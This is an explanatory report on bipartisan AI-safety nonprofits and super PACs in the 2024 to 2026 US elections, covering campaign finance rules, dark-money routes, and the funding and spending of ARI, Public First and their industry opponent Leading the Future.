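# Bipartisan Political Groups and Election Spending for AI Safety in the United States, 2024 to 2026

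## How money enters US elections, and what divided the two sides on AI

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, whether people misuse a system or its makers lose control of it. For years its American supporters worked mainly through research and quiet lobbying. Between 2024 and 2026, some of them founded nonprofits and political committees, put former members of Congress from both parties in charge, and spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 midterms to help candidates who wanted rules for AI developers. The largest of these efforts was the Public First network, led by Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah.

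Their main opponent was Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. AI investors and executives launched it in August 2025 to promote light regulation and a single set of national rules. By the end of June 2026, the two networks had spent at least $44 million on 40 House and Senate candidates, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). By their own account, they had raised more than $200 million.

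### What the law limits and what it leaves open

Federal law sets a low limit on what a person may give a candidate and almost no limit on what that person may spend outside the campaign to help the candidate. Campaign professionals call money given directly to a campaign "hard money." For 2025 and 2026, an individual may give a candidate $3,500 per election, according to *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025) from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers campaign finance law. Primary and general elections count separately, so a person can normally give a candidate $7,000. Companies and unions may give nothing from their own treasuries. Since a 2014 Supreme Court ruling, federal law has not capped the total a person may give across all candidates. A group of like-minded donors can therefore matter a good deal. If three hundred people each give the primary maximum to a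 House campaign, it receives just over $1 million.

Outside spending took its present form in 2010. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that companies and unions could pay for independent expenditures, which are ads that urge voters to elect or defeat a named candidate and are not coordinated with any campaign. Two months later, a federal appeals court held in *SpeechNow* that the government could not limit contributions to committees that make only such expenditures. These committees became known as super PACs. *The State of Campaign Finance Policy* (2025), a guide by Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, describes the two rulings as arguably the most fundamental change in campaign finance law in decades.

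A super PAC may accept any amount of money from a person, company or union, according to the FEC's *Registering as a Super PAC*. It may not give candidates money, goods or services, or pay for ads planned with them. Like a campaign, it must report the name, address, occupation and employer of anyone who gives it more than $200 in a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Campaign Finance Law* (2019).

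Tax law governs nonprofits more than election law does. A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, is a "social welfare" organization. It can lobby without limit and campaign for candidates, as long as campaigning is not its primary activity. How much campaigning that allows is unclear. Chung (2025), in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, explains that it depends on the facts of each case, and that staff and volunteer time count as well as money. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) proposed clearer rules in 2013 but did not finish them after receiving a record number of public comments, and Congress has since barred the agency from spending money on new ones. Since 2020, a 501(c)(4) has not had to report its donors' names, even to the IRS. It reports the size of each large gift and keeps the names on file, and the IRS can ask to see them.

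Nonprofits often buy issue ads, which praise or criticize a politician over a policy without telling people how to vote. Some ask people to call the politician's office. Sponsors usually don't have to report these ads to the FEC. But a sponsor must report its spending if it spends more than $10,000 in a year on broadcast, cable or satellite ads that refer to a candidate within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. It has to name donors only if they gave at least $1,000 for the purpose of such ads, so it doesn't have to name those who gave to the organization generally. These requirements don't apply to online ads.

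### One donation, two routes

An investor who wants to spend $1 million supporting a House candidate can give only $7,000 of it to the campaign. The rest has to be spent some other way.

If the investor writes a check to a super PAC, the super PAC's next regular report lists the amount and the investor's name, address, occupation and employer. The super PAC must report its ad spending sooner. Up to the twentieth day before an election, it must tell the FEC within 48 hours once it has spent $10,000 on a race. After that, it must report within 24 hours each time it spends $1,000. These reports show which candidate the ads concern and whether they support or oppose that candidate, and the ads themselves carry the super PAC's name. A reporter can therefore learn of the ads within a day or two and look up the investor when the regular report is filed.

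Super PACs disclose their spending in fast reports but name their donors only in the regular ones. A super PAC that raises its money late enough can therefore run ads before the public knows who paid for them. *Dark Money Strategies Evolve to Keep Funders Hidden* (Petry, 2026) describes groups that exploit the rules to hide their funders until after Election Day.

Alternatively, the investor gives the $1 million to a 501(c)(4), and the nonprofit gives $1 million to the super PAC. The super PAC files the same reports on the same schedule, but they now name the nonprofit as the donor. Months later, the nonprofit's tax return will show its payment to the super PAC and a $1 million gift from an unnamed donor. Often the same people run both organizations. Sludge's *The Shell Game Donors Use to Hide Their Identities* (2026) uses the common term "gray money" for this arrangement, in which the filing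 looks like disclosure but the original donor stays hidden. People more often call it "dark money," a term that also covers all other election spending by nonprofits and shell companies that don't name their funders.

A court ruling is part of the reason the nonprofit does not buy the ads itself. Until 2018, a nonprofit that made independent expenditures had to name only donors who had earmarked their gifts for a particular ad, and in practice it named almost nobody. A federal judge struck down that rule, and nonprofits then had to identify donors who gave at least $200 to support independent expenditures in general. The Congressional Research Service's *Donor Disclosure* (2018) noted that a nonprofit could avoid the new duty by giving to a super PAC and letting the super PAC buy the ads. Giving through a super PAC can therefore keep the nonprofit's donors more private, even though the super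 PAC discloses its own donors.

A 501(c)(4) nonprofit that sent everything it raised to super PACs would put its tax status at risk, so it also needs a real program of lobbying or public education. Even so, Petry puts dark money in the 2024 federal races at $1.9 billion or more, nearly double the previous record. In September, The Nation (2026) published a tally of $642 million in secret money that had gone into PACs for the 2026 midterms. Public First Action, the nonprofit at the center of the Public First network, does not publish its donors.

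Disclosure can fail on the spending side too. By law, a committee must report whom it pays and for what, and it may not hide the real vendors behind a shell company. In *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center accuses several committees of doing so. It has also filed a complaint about Leading the Future.

### The ban on federal contractors

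Companies with federal contracts may not give to candidates, parties, super PACs or other political committees, and may not pay for independent expenditures of their own. *Citizens United* left this ban in place. The ban is meant to stop companies from buying contracts with donations, or appearing to. Campaign Legal Center's *Guarding Against Pay-to-Play in Federal Contracts* recounts how the courts have upheld it while striking down other limits.

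According to the FEC's *Federal government contractors* (2024), the ban on political contributions by federal contractors starts when an agency asks for bids or when talks begin, whichever comes sooner, and lasts until the company has finished the work or the talks have ended. It explicitly covers contributions to super PACs, as well as gifts "to any person for any political purpose or use". That wording is broad enough that a contractor giving to a nonprofit has reason to care how the nonprofit uses the money.

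The ban has wide exemptions. It does not cover state and local elections. A contractor's shareholders, officers and employees may give as much of their own money as they like, and the company may run a traditional PAC that collects limited donations from its staff. Palantir, for example, builds AI systems for government agencies and could not lawfully give to a super PAC while it holds federal contracts, but its cofounder Joe Lonsdale could, and he is a donor to Leading the Future. According to Campaign Legal Center, the FEC does not search filings for illegal gifts by contractors, and instead acts when a watchdog finds one and complains.

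### State laws or one federal rulebook

By 2025 Congress had passed no general law on advanced AI, and states had begun to write their own. New York's RAISE Act, co-written by state assemblyman Alex Bores, requires large developers to publish information on their safeguards and report safety incidents. California has a similar law. The political fight was over whether a federal law or order should override such state laws, which is called preemption.

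The industry argues that a company releases one model nationwide and cannot sensibly build it to fifty sets of rules. In an early ad against Bores, Leading the Future warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", and the group also argues that delay would help China. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, an idea that OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had supported, but the Senate removed the moratorium.

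Supporters of state laws respond that there was no federal law to replace them. They argue that if Congress overrides state laws before writing federal standards, it may never write them, and AI companies would lose their main reason to accept any. Anthropic, an AI developer, gave $20 million to Public First Action in February 2026 and described the group as opposing efforts "to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards".

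The two camps disagree mostly about what counts as "adequate", because neither rejects in principle what the other wants. Carson told CNBC that if Washington produced a comprehensive approach, preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order". Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, denied that the group opposed state laws and pointed out that it supported the RAISE Act. Both networks accept some guardrails, and their positions on protecting children online overlap. Preemption can also be partial. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, cited a children's online safety bill that many Democrats had backed, whose federal privacy standard was a floor that states could build on.

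The two sides still disagreed about how strict the law should be. Leading the Future came to support the RAISE Act only after Governor Kathy Hochul had persuaded lawmakers to weaken the bill's reporting requirements and reduce its penalties. The group then spent about $8 million against Bores, who had wanted the stronger version. A "national framework" could mean a strict law or one that required almost nothing. Congress was not close to passing either, but a candidate's view on preemption was the best available sign of which one they would vote for.

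Some observers see a commercial rivalry behind the political fight. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, from June 2026, the technology critic Molly White said that the fight mirrors the competition between OpenAI and Anthropic. The comparison is imperfect, because Leading the Future's main funders include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, but not OpenAI itself, and a rivalry between two firms does not explain why Republicans and Democrats each split over preemption.

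### Leading the Future and the Fairshake model

Leading the Future was announced in August 2025 with $100 million in backing and plans to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* that it would back friendly politicians of both parties and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back. Its positions would mostly match those of David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency and a critic of "AI doomers". Of its two leaders, Vlasto had worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo, and Zac Moffatt had been digital director of Republican Mitt Romney's presidential campaign. The network also has an arm for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans.

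Most of Leading the Future's money came from Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman. Other donors include Lonsdale, the angel investor Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity. The group said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but Michigan Public put the total at "more than $75 million" in June 2026. The group's figure is higher perhaps because it includes pledges or money in affiliated organizations. By June 2026, the group had spent $23.5 million, according to the tracking group OpenSecrets. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) gives a larger figure, over $180 million, but that covers AI companies, executives and investors on both sides, including Anthropic.

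The design copies Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which had Andreessen Horowitz among its largest donors and Vlasto as a spokesman. Fairshake spent $200 million on the 2024 elections, according to CNBC, supporting friendly candidates in both parties. It spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, which she lost, and helped defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry. Congress then passed a law on stablecoins, digital tokens that hold a fixed value against the dollar, and moved ahead on a broader bill the industry wanted.

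It is hard to say how much of this the money caused. Brown was a Democrat running in a state that Donald Trump carried easily, and Porter faced Adam Schiff, who was better known and better funded. In theory, though, the model can work without the money deciding many races, as long as other politicians believe that it might. White expected the AI super PACs to use their victories "as sort of a threat towards other candidates", and donors spend nothing on attacking a legislator who stays silent on AI to avoid a $10 million campaign against them.

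There were reasons to doubt that Fairshake's model would work for AI. Few voters had strong feelings about cryptocurrency, so its backers met little resistance, but a Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center found that 70% of Americans opposed new AI data centers in their area. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that the AI super PACs were changing tactics by late October 2026 in the face of bipartisan backlash. Fairshake's Republican arm, Defend American Jobs, also did poorly in the general election. Only $15.9 million of its $72.5 million, or 22%, backed winning candidates, according to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026), which uses filings through November 13. That result had more to do with a bad year for Republicans than with cryptocurrency, since the big Republican super PACs for the House and Senate managed only 3% or 4%.

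### Effective altruism and its reputation by 2024

The AI safety side had a different handicap, in that its opponents could label it "effective altruist." Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that grew up around a group of Oxford philosophers about 2010 and tries to do the most good per dollar or hour. It first favored cheap programs with measurable results, such as mosquito nets to prevent malaria. Many members later came to think that preventing a global catastrophe, even an unlikely one, could save more lives than any charity for the poor, and EA donors paid for much of the early research on catastrophic risk from AI. Anyone who worked on that problem before about 2022 probably had an EA grant, employer or friend.

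Two events made the connection a liability. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed with billions of dollars of its customers' money missing. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the movement's most famous donor and had said he was getting rich to give the money away. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Two of the directors who had voted to remove him had EA ties. The board had not cited AI safety as its reason, but many people in Silicon Valley blamed the movement and took the episode as a warning about what its members would do with power.

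EA also had a poor electoral record. In 2022 a super PAC called Protect Our Future spent $28 million, nearly all of it from Bankman-Fried, with the stated aim of preventing pandemics. It backed 27 candidates, all in Democratic primaries. It spent about $10 million, more than a third of the total, supporting Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate from the EA movement running for a new House seat in Oregon. That was an extraordinary sum for a primary, and local voters heard at least as much about the out-of-state billionaire as about pandemics. Flynn lost to Andrea Salinas, a state legislator.

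Critics suspected that Protect Our Future's focus on pandemics was a cover for cryptocurrency lobbying. The fund denied this, and the evidence is circumstantial. Eight of its candidates also had support from Web3 Forward, a cryptocurrency super PAC, but many Democrats were friendly to the industry that year. A simpler objection is that even if the fund chose its candidates honestly, every politician it helped knew whose money it was and who would decide on the next check. The fund had also done nothing for Republicans, who took control of the White House and both houses of Congress in January 2025.

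## Americans for Responsible Innovation and the first AI safety super PAC

Before Leading the Future existed, two groups tried to build a bipartisan organization for AI safety in Washington. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a lobbying nonprofit, started in late 2023 and raised more than $5 million in 2024. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, announced the other group, a super PAC, in March 2024, but it seems to have accomplished very little.

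### ARI's founders and staff

ARI's founders were Brad Carson, its president, and Eric Gastfriend, its executive director, who had earlier cofounded an addiction treatment company. Carson, a Democrat, represented a conservative district in eastern Oklahoma in the House from 2001 to 2005. He gave up the seat to run for the Senate in 2004 and lost to the Republican Tom Coburn. Under President Obama he was the Army's general counsel, then its under secretary, and then the acting head of personnel policy for the Defense Department. He became president of the University of Tulsa in 2021. Few others in AI safety had won Republican votes or held senior national security jobs.

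At first Carson worked part time. ARI's tax return for 2024, which Siviq republishes, lists him as working ten hours a week without pay. ARI had eight employees that year. Its senior lobbyist, Douglass Calidas, was the best paid, with about $439,000 in base pay, compared with $253,000 for Gastfriend.

ARI hired from both parties. Calidas had been chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. His colleague Satya Thallam had worked in the White House budget office during Donald Trump's first term and had been chief economist of the Senate's homeland security committee. ARI's outside lobbyists included Patrick Hayes, a former chief of staff to Senator Joe Manchin, according to ProPublica's *Lobbying by Americans for Responsible Innovation*.

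ARI's ten principles would also offend few people in either party. They include "maintaining America's lead" and "embracing transformation," which a Republican friendly to the industry could accept, and "regulating according to risk" and "avoiding regulatory capture," which suit the industry's critics. None of them commits ARI to a particular law. The group says it works on current harms and national security as well as emerging risks, so it could approach a congressional office about deepfakes or China without first arguing that AI might cause a catastrophe.

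### What ARI spent on lobbying

ARI spent $23,064 in 2023 and $2.59 million in 2024. Of the 2024 total, $1.36 million went to the program it calls "advocacy and lobbying," including salaries. It paid two outside firms $467,500 to lobby, spent $6,197 on advertising, and reported no campaign activity.

Lobbying disclosures use a narrower definition of lobbying than the tax return and give lower figures. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) reported $230,000 in lobbying expenses to the Senate for July to September. Spending then rose, and Legis1, a service that tracks Congress, counted $2.81 million between April 2024 and early 2026, or roughly $350,000 to $400,000 a quarter. The total is approximate. Legis1 credits one of ARI's firms, Navigators Global, with $140,000 for the whole period, while the tax return shows $240,000 for 2024 alone.

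ARI's spending was large for a new nonprofit but small compared with that of the companies it wants regulated. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.97 million on federal lobbying and OpenAI spent $1.2 million (Quartz, 2026). Together, they spent more in those three months than ARI did in its first two years.

### Three campaigns

ARI's most visible success was the 2025 defeat of the House's ten-year moratorium on state AI rules. ARI helped organize a June 3 letter to Congress from state lawmakers who opposed the moratorium. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, 260 lawmakers from all 50 states signed it, with 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill.

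The signers were under 4% of the country's state legislators, so the letter's strength was its party balance. Half of them were Republicans, so Republican senators could not easily dismiss opposition to the moratorium as a Democratic cause, and many signers were defending their own power to legislate. But ARI was one of several organizers, and 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also objected to the moratorium, so the Senate might well have removed it without the letter.

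Congress rejected preemption of state AI laws a second time later in 2025, but the Trump administration then began to challenge those laws through executive action, which does not need a Senate vote.

ARI also lobbied on the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them quickly. Trump signed it in May 2025. ARI's contribution was probably small, because Klobuchar and the Texas Republican Ted Cruz sponsored the bill, the first lady campaigned for it, and hardly anyone in Congress voted against it. The bill gave ARI a chance to work with both parties on AI legislation that was likely to pass.

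A third campaign failed. In 2024 ARI wanted Congress to give a permanent legal basis to the US AI Safety Institute, a small Commerce Department office that tested advanced models. ARI and a technology trade association organized a letter of support from more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits. ARI's lobbyists were also working on the bill that funds the department. Congress adjourned without acting, and in 2025 the Trump administration removed "safety" from the institute's name. ARI could not get this modest measure passed even with much of the industry on its side. The moratorium was easier to fight because its opponents only had to block it.

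### Who paid for ARI

As a 501(c)(4), ARI does not have to name its donors, but it names some. ARI's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* lists Inclusive Abundance Action, an advocacy group; Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organization of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar; and Coefficient Giving. It also lists Carson and Gastfriend, each with his wife, and the software entrepreneur Steve Newman.

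Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the most important name on the list. It is the largest funder in the effective altruism movement, and most of its money comes from Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to ARI of $3 million over two years for "general support," meaning ARI could decide how to use it.

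The grant appears to have come through the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, a 501(c)(4) with Tuna as president and Moskovitz as a director, according to ProPublica's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*. Grantable's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, a profile based on the fund's reported grants, lists $2,948,728 to ARI in 2024. This is probably the same $3 million, since accountants often value a promise of future payment slightly below its face amount. The listed amount is 56% of the $5.24 million in contributions that ARI reported for the year.

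ARI has a sister organization, the Center for Responsible Innovation, which does research and education. The center is a 501(c)(3) charity, so donations to it are tax-deductible, but it may do only limited lobbying and may not take part in elections. Open Philanthropy recommended a separate grant of $3 million over two years to the center, bringing its total commitment to the two groups to $6 million. Holdings' *Center For Responsible Innovation Ltd*, a nonprofit profile, puts the center's annual revenue at $4.6 million. Founders Pledge, a charity whose entrepreneur members promise to give away part of their wealth, has also funded the center and recommends ARI to donors.

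ARI says that it takes no money from for-profit corporations or from outside the United States, and that it operates "fully independently" of its donors. The corporate rule keeps an AI company from paying ARI to lobby against a competitor, but it does not cover people who made their fortunes at technology companies, such as ARI's largest known donor. Carson's later group, Public First Action, has no such ban on corporate money and took money from Anthropic.

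The claim of independence is harder to assess. There is no public evidence that Open Philanthropy told ARI what to say, and a general support grant gives the donor less control than one tied to a project. But ARI ended 2024 with about $265,000 in cash and savings, enough for five or six weeks at that year's rate of spending. Nearly all its other assets were $3.1 million in promised donations, so it had reason to consider its main funder's preferences even without instructions.

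### Naming some donors and naming none

ARI's donor list gives no amounts, so a couple who gave a few thousand dollars would look the same as a foundation that gave millions. The list introduces both the organizations and the individuals with the word "including," so there may be other donors whom ARI does not name. In the public copy of the 2024 tax return, the schedule of contributors is blank, without even the size of each gift. The $3 million figure is public because Open Philanthropy chose to publish its grants. Otherwise, a reader could have learned that Open Philanthropy supported ARI but not that it supplied more than half of the money.

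Even so, a partial donor list is much better than none. A congressional aide who meets an ARI lobbyist can quickly find out that an EA funder supports the group and discount its advice. Nobody can do that with Public First Action, which names none of its individual donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* noted the irony that a group asking AI companies for transparency had passed at least $5.5 million in anonymous money to super PACs. The law treats the two nonprofits alike, but ARI chose to disclose more about its donors.

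Some donors prefer anonymity because they fear harassment, and others work in the industry and may worry about their careers. Naming donors also gives opponents material for attacks, and critics have used Open Philanthropy's grants to present ARI as a front for effective altruism. But these reasons apply to lobbying as much as to elections, and ARI named its funders and still grew. The case for disclosure is, if anything, stronger for election ads, because a senator's staff can look into a lobbyist, while a voter who sees a 30-second ad usually has only the sponsor's name to go on.

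ARI does have one arm that must name its donors, ARI PAC, a traditional political action committee that gives capped donations directly to candidates. According to its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), ARI PAC took in $163,343 between January 1 and June 3, 2026, gave $107,000 to candidates and other committees, and made no independent expenditures. In the last three weeks of that period, it gave $20,000 to committees linked to seven Republican and five Democratic politicians, mostly in $1,000 donations. The recipients included Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Representative Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat.

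Even a $1,000 check can get a lobbyist into a fundraiser and a few minutes with the candidate. The PAC's donors in those weeks included technical staff at Anthropic and at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. AI company employees thus helped fund ARI's political work despite its ban on corporate money, though a person may give such a PAC no more than $5,000 a year.

### Mark Beall's super PAC

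Beall announced Americans for AI Safety on March 11, 2024, just after ARI had registered to lobby. He told VentureBeat that it was "to our knowledge, the first AI safety Super PAC." Beall had led AI policy at the Defense Department and then cofounded and run Gladstone AI, a consulting firm. His partner in the super PAC was Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican consultant who had worked on school choice and in the early Tea Party movement. Like ARI, the group called itself bipartisan, and it planned a national campaign to educate voters about AI policy. Beall said it had "initial investments" and would raise millions of dollars within months.

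The launch coincided with the release of a report on the dangers of advanced AI that Gladstone had written for the State Department, which paid $250,000 for it. Beall was one of its three authors. The timing brought attention but made a government-funded study look like publicity for a political committee. Gladstone said that the super PAC was entirely separate and that it had played no part in choosing the date. People in the industry attacked the report online. One AI executive called its warning about open source models "very silly," and a critic of AI safety pointed out that one of its authors had written with interest about the "paperclip maximizer," a thought experiment in which an AI destroys the world to make paperclips.

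No FEC filing by Americans for AI Safety has come to light, so there is no reliable figure for what it raised or spent, and no evidence that it ran an ad or supported a candidate. A political committee must register with the FEC once it raises or spends more than $1,000 in a year, and must then file regular reports. The group may have registered under another name, or never raised enough to need to. Beall probably did not raise the millions he hoped for, since a super PAC with that much money would be hard to miss.

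The most likely reason is a shortage of willing donors. Effective altruists were the obvious people to ask, but they had good reason to stay out of elections in March 2024, when Sam Bankman-Fried was about to be sentenced. Anyone who wrote Beall a large check would have appeared by name in a public filing. When VentureBeat asked whether he would approach effective altruist organizations, Beall said only that he wanted the biggest coalition possible. The Open Philanthropy Action Fund, a 501(c)(4), could legally have given to a super PAC, but that year it committed nearly $3 million to ARI's lobbying instead.

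Beall's group also had little to campaign on. In early 2024, few candidates had taken a position on AI, Congress had not voted on preemption, and there was no industry super PAC to oppose. It is hard to persuade donors to support or oppose candidates whose positions are unknown. A general campaign to educate voters would have been very expensive in a presidential election year, and donors would have had no particular race to point to afterward.

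Both founders kept working on AI, but through nonprofits. Beall went to the AI Policy Network, which lobbies in Washington, and Steinhauser went to the Alliance for Secure AI, which tries to reach conservatives. When Carson turned to super PACs in late 2025, he had an opponent and an issue, both of which Beall had lacked. Leading the Future was preparing to spend heavily, and the moratorium had shown which politicians cared about state AI laws.

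## Public First: one nonprofit and a super PAC for each party

On November 25, 2025, three months after Leading the Future's launch, Carson and Chris Stewart announced that they would raise $50 million to elect candidates who favored safeguards on AI. They planned a super PAC for each party and a nonprofit to work on policy. The Hill, as quoted in Slashdot's *Two Former US Congressmen Announce Fundraising for Candidates Supporting AI Regulation*, called the effort a counterweight to the industry's groups.

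Stewart gave the new network a Republican leader. ARI had hired Republicans, but a Democrat ran it. Stewart had been an Air Force pilot and a writer of thrillers and popular histories before he won a House seat in Utah in 2012. He sat on the Intelligence Committee, defended Donald Trump there during the first impeachment inquiry, and resigned in September 2023 because his wife was ill. When the network launched, he had been out of Congress for two years, compared with Carson's twenty, and still knew many of the Republicans it wanted to reach.

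### Four organizations

Carson and Stewart together lead Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit that is the parent of three super PACs. Carson leads Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats, and Stewart leads Defending Our Values PAC, which supports Republicans, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*, a profile in Molly White's database of political spending by technology companies. The third super PAC, Public First, is bipartisan. Early news stories also used "Public First" for the nonprofit.

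The Public First super PAC takes donations from people who are willing to let the network decide which party gets their money, and then passes the money on. By September 30, 2026, it had raised $4.9 million, mostly from Anthropic employees, according to *Public First* (2026), part of Transformer's campaign finance tracker. It sent $4.05 million to the Democratic PAC and $300,000 to the Republican one. It had bought no election ads by December 2026.

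Defending Our Values PAC, the Republican super PAC, has its own treasurer and a Phoenix address. Its *Statement of Organization* (2026), filed with the FEC in August, also lists the other two super PACs, which share a street address in Washington. Anyone who looks up the Republican PAC can therefore quickly find its Democratic counterpart.

### Why each party has its own super PAC

Having a separate super PAC for each party mainly helps candidates. An ad must name its sponsor, and a Republican in a primary does not want help from a sponsor that also pays for Democrats' ads. A single committee's FEC page would have listed Carlos De La Cruz, a Texas Republican, beside Alex Bores, a Manhattan Democrat, and either man's opponent could have used that against him.

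Staffing is probably another reason, because political consultants usually work for one party. Meta, which also funds a PAC for each party, works with a Republican operative, Brian Baker, and a Democratic firm, Hilltop Public Solutions, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). Leading the Future has the same design.

Some of the largest donors gave to both parties' PACs, so they do not seem to have needed separate ones. Jan Leike, an Anthropic researcher, gave $100,000 to each party's PAC and $400,000 to the bipartisan PAC. Todor Markov, who works at Meta's AI lab, gave $50,000 to each party's PAC.

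By December 1, 2026, the Democratic PAC had made $18.5 million in independent expenditures, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026), and the Republican PAC had made $7.9 million, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). The Democratic PAC spent $15 million of its total on Bores's race. Excluding that race, the Republican PAC spent more than twice as much.

A suspicious Republican could still object to the PACs' choice of targets. The Democratic PAC spent about $600,000 against Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, while the Republican PAC spent money against two other Republicans and no Democrats.

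### What the network wanted

Public First Action had four main aims:

- **Transparency.** Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, should disclose more about their systems and the risks.
- **Safeguards.** The government should require protections against serious harm. This is the vaguest of the aims.
- **Export controls.** The United States should restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China and other adversaries.
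- **No preemption without federal rules.** Congress should not override state AI laws unless it puts adequate protections in their place.

The first aim depended on the last, because the transparency rules that already existed were state laws.

The network's support for export controls could appeal to Republicans who were tough on China, but it also conflicted with President Trump's policy. In late 2025 he had allowed the chipmaker Nvidia to sell advanced AI chips to China.

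The network said little publicly about catastrophic risk. *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* (Urwin, 2026) quotes the launch press release, in which Carson spoke of "risks to our children, jobs, national security, and humanity". By the following June, Stewart was listing children, workers and China as the nonpartisan issues, with no mention of humanity. ARI had made a similar choice in its principles. This makes political sense, since a senator can defend a vote to protect children more easily than a vote to prevent an AI takeover. But a voter who saw only the network's ads might not have guessed that concern about catastrophic risk had brought many of its supporters to the issue.

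The first ads, in February 2026, followed this approach. The nonprofit, Public First Action, praised Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who was running for governor, for her work on children's online safety. The super PAC Defending Our Values backed Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska for reelection because of his support for chip controls. Birnbaum identified the organization behind each campaign in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*.

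The Blackburn ad also praised her TRUMP America AI Act, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate*. The bill would write into law Trump's call for a national framework, made in an executive order aimed at state AI laws. That was an odd bill for an opponent of preemption to advertise, but the choice makes more sense if Carson and Stewart meant what they said about accepting preemption in exchange for real federal rules.

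### Choosing candidates

Also in February, Public First Action announced a questionnaire for candidates for the House, the Senate, governor and state attorney general. Axios reported that the questionnaire covered transparency, child protection, effects on workers, national security risks, whistleblower protections, and how federal and state governments should share responsibility for AI.

The state offices belonged on the list because governors sign or veto AI bills and attorneys general enforce many state laws. The questionnaire also addressed a problem Mark Beall's super PAC had faced, because candidates who answered had to take a position on AI. The group said it wanted to make AI a standard campaign topic.

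Public First planned to support 30 to 50 candidates from both parties in state and federal races. In July, Carson raised the target to between 50 and 60 races. Federal filings show that by December 1, the two party PACs had supported only 13 candidates and opposed three. All but two of these candidates were running for the House.

The PACs' federal reports leave out state races and most issue ads, so the network may have come closer to its target than those reports show. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) described Public First Action as the largest pro-regulation group in state races. In July the nonprofit announced a $15 million project to support Republicans who had backed guardrails, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. That was nearly twice what Defending Our Values spent on independent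 expenditures in the whole election. The project began with more than $7 million in ads featuring Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody and Representative Byron Donalds.

Donalds was a strange choice if Public First Action wanted to reward the industry's opponents, because Leading the Future had also backed him, putting $5 million toward his campaign for governor of Florida. Perhaps Public First Action wanted to encourage one of his positions, or to be on good terms with a likely governor.

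Personal ties may also have mattered. Defending Our Values spent about $1 million supporting Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, more than on anyone except De La Cruz. Maloy had been Stewart's legal counsel in Congress and won his seat after he resigned. Stewart's knowledge of the state and the candidate was a legitimate reason to get involved, but a questionnaire on AI policy would not reveal it. In June, KSL's *The national AI policy showdown is being decided in Utah's backyard* put the two AI networks' combined spending on Utah's congressional primaries at more than $1.3 million.

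### What the group claimed and what it filed

Most of the network's well-known fundraising figures come from its leaders. By late February 2026, the group had raised nearly $50 million and increased its goal to $75 million, according to Axios. In April, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reported Carson's claim that the nonprofit had more than $50 million in cash, along with the super PACs' much smaller balances. On June 30, the group said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*.

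| Date | Amount | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 25, 2025 | $50 million | Fundraising goal | The group, via Slashdot |
| Late February 2026 | Nearly $50 million | Raised so far | The group, via Axios |
| Late February 2026 | $75 million | New fundraising goal | The group, via Axios |
| March 31, 2026 | About $2.8 million | Cash held by the three super PACs | FEC filings, via Axios |
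| April 2026 | More than $50 million | Cash held by the nonprofit | Carson, via Axios |
| June 30, 2026 | More than $80 million | Raised since the launch | The group, via Axios |
| September 30, 2026 | About $29.7 million | Raised by the three super PACs, without transfers among them | FEC filings, via Transformer |

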